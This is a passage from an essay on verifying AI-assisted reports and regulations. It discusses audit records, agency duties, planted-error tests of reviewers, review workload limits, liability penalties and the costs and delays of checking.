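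The declaration reveals little about quality. If most suppliers use AI, most will tick "yes", and the province still won't know whether their claims are grounded. The right to audit is more useful, but only if the supplier has kept records to audit, which is why Alberta asks its contractors to keep careful documentation. A government may have few options afterwards. In *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, Brake (August 2026) reported that emails showed Deloitte had helped the province draft its response to the original story.

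A buyer should therefore ask for the records in the contract, before the work begins. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, lists questions for government agencies that include which prompts they used, what the model produced, what staff did with it and how they checked it. A similar list for the water plant would be:

- a copy of the record behind each decisive claim, with the passage marked
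- the prompts and all the drafts, including discarded ones
- the computer system's own logs of any tests that a model ran
- a note of who checked what, and what they found

A supplier can save these files with almost no effort while the work is going on, but may be unable to reconstruct them a year later. Some will contain confidential material, which a reviewer can inspect at the supplier's office.

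### Duties on government agencies

Ascher and Lewis point out in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that American agencies already have to explain the assumptions and defend the method of any mathematical model they rely on to make regulations. They infer that an agency that relies on a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results, and why it considers them reliable.

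DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that did this would be abandoning its duty to deliberate. They call their analysis provisional, and the courts have yet to settle most of these questions. Courts also enforce the duty only if somebody sues. In the teen pregnancy case, the plaintiffs were dismantling their programmes before the judge ruled.

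### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

An organisation that reviews many assessments can measure what share of errors it catches by planting some in a copy of one. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

Suppose a colleague plants ten errors in a document, and the reviewer finds seven of them along with 14 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the document had about 14 / 0.7 = 20 real errors, and about six remain. This estimate is rough because finding seven of ten planted errors is consistent with a detection rate from about 35% to 93%. The document could have had from about 15 to 40 real errors.

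Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the estimate of remaining errors is probably too low. The colleague should also delete a hazard or two, to test whether reviewers notice omissions, and keep a list of every change. The altered copy must never reach the decision-makers.

### Better judgement or stricter rules?

Williams thinks institutions rely too much on procedure because they lack evidence. The New York courts tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully, but nobody can tell them how often a given tool fails at a given task. One firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed invented citations in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*. Williams wants researchers to supply error rates for particular tasks, shared benchmarks, and software that organisations can use to test tools on their own documents. Reviewers could then concentrate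 on the most likely errors.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, doubts that reviewers can keep up however well they judge. Review works only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of documents, *L* the review time each one needs, and *C* the reviewers' available time. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers buys only 2.6 years. Using AI to judge the documents brings back the errors that review is supposed to catch. Naito would therefore limit what enters review without judging its content. Each submission would get a score based on things anyone can count, such as pages, claims and references. Submitters who went over a cap could still get in, for example by accepting a longer wait.

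In Naito's simulations, which used assumed inputs, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with improving review alone. Naito describes the scheme as a way to gain time. It is meant for institutions that accept documents from anyone, such as patent offices and courts, but the town council receives only one assessment, so it has nothing to cap. A short assessment without supporting evidence would also score well, so someone still has to read the assessments that pass.

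Liability rules make whoever signs a document responsible for its errors. *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026) reports that New Brunswick's workplace safety regulator listed common errors in AI-written safety policies and told employers that using AI does not replace their duty of due diligence. Conferences can impose similar rules on reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference ICML rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on using AI.

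A penalty deters only if people expect to be caught. Suppose a consultancy saves A$50,000 by skipping its checks, and outsiders notice an unsupported claim one time in twenty. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed A$1 million, more than twice the fee for Deloitte's Australian review. Better content checks raise the chance of being caught, so a smaller penalty can be effective. Penalties and content checks therefore complement each other more than the debate suggests. For a single dangerous decision, though, checking the content has to come first, because a penalty paid after an accident doesn't undo it.

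### Cost, delay and drafting to pass

Checking uses up some of the time that AI saves. Lijo cites figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, in which experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one. If an expert reviews every output, even a model that drafts instantly can make the work at most 3.7 times faster. That is still a large saving, and the five steps for the water plant take about three working days. Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University, told The Canadian Press that governments should expect better reports from consultants who use AI, because the tools save them time and money. A buyer could reasonably ask consultants to use some of that saving for checking.

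Delay is a more serious problem. Officials at the US Department of Transportation hope to have AI do most of the drafting of regulations, and Tech Policy Press quotes the department's general counsel as saying that "it shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes" to get a draft. Fast drafting can still lead to delays, since former officials warn that courts may overturn actions associated with the technology, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

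Some decisions can't wait three days, such as whether to disconnect a server that may be under attack. In those cases, the reviewer can check only the claims the decision depends on, and the decision-maker can choose something easy to reverse. Disconnecting the server for an afternoon needs less evidence than replacing it. The water plant has no such emergency, so the council can vote to keep a night operator for another month.

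Writers will learn to tailor their assessments to pass the checks. Some of this is harmless or even useful, since a writer who expects a reference check has a reason to cite real sources. The reviewer can make harmful tailoring harder by choosing the sample after the document arrives, taking logs directly from the computer system, and not revealing which result the second person will re-derive.

The hazard comparison is easier to game because a writer who knows the standard checklists can mention every item in an empty sentence. Requiring a cause, a consequence and a safeguard for each critical hazard helps, but a model can produce all three in seconds. An engineer still has to check whether the safeguard would work at this particular plant when it is unstaffed at night.
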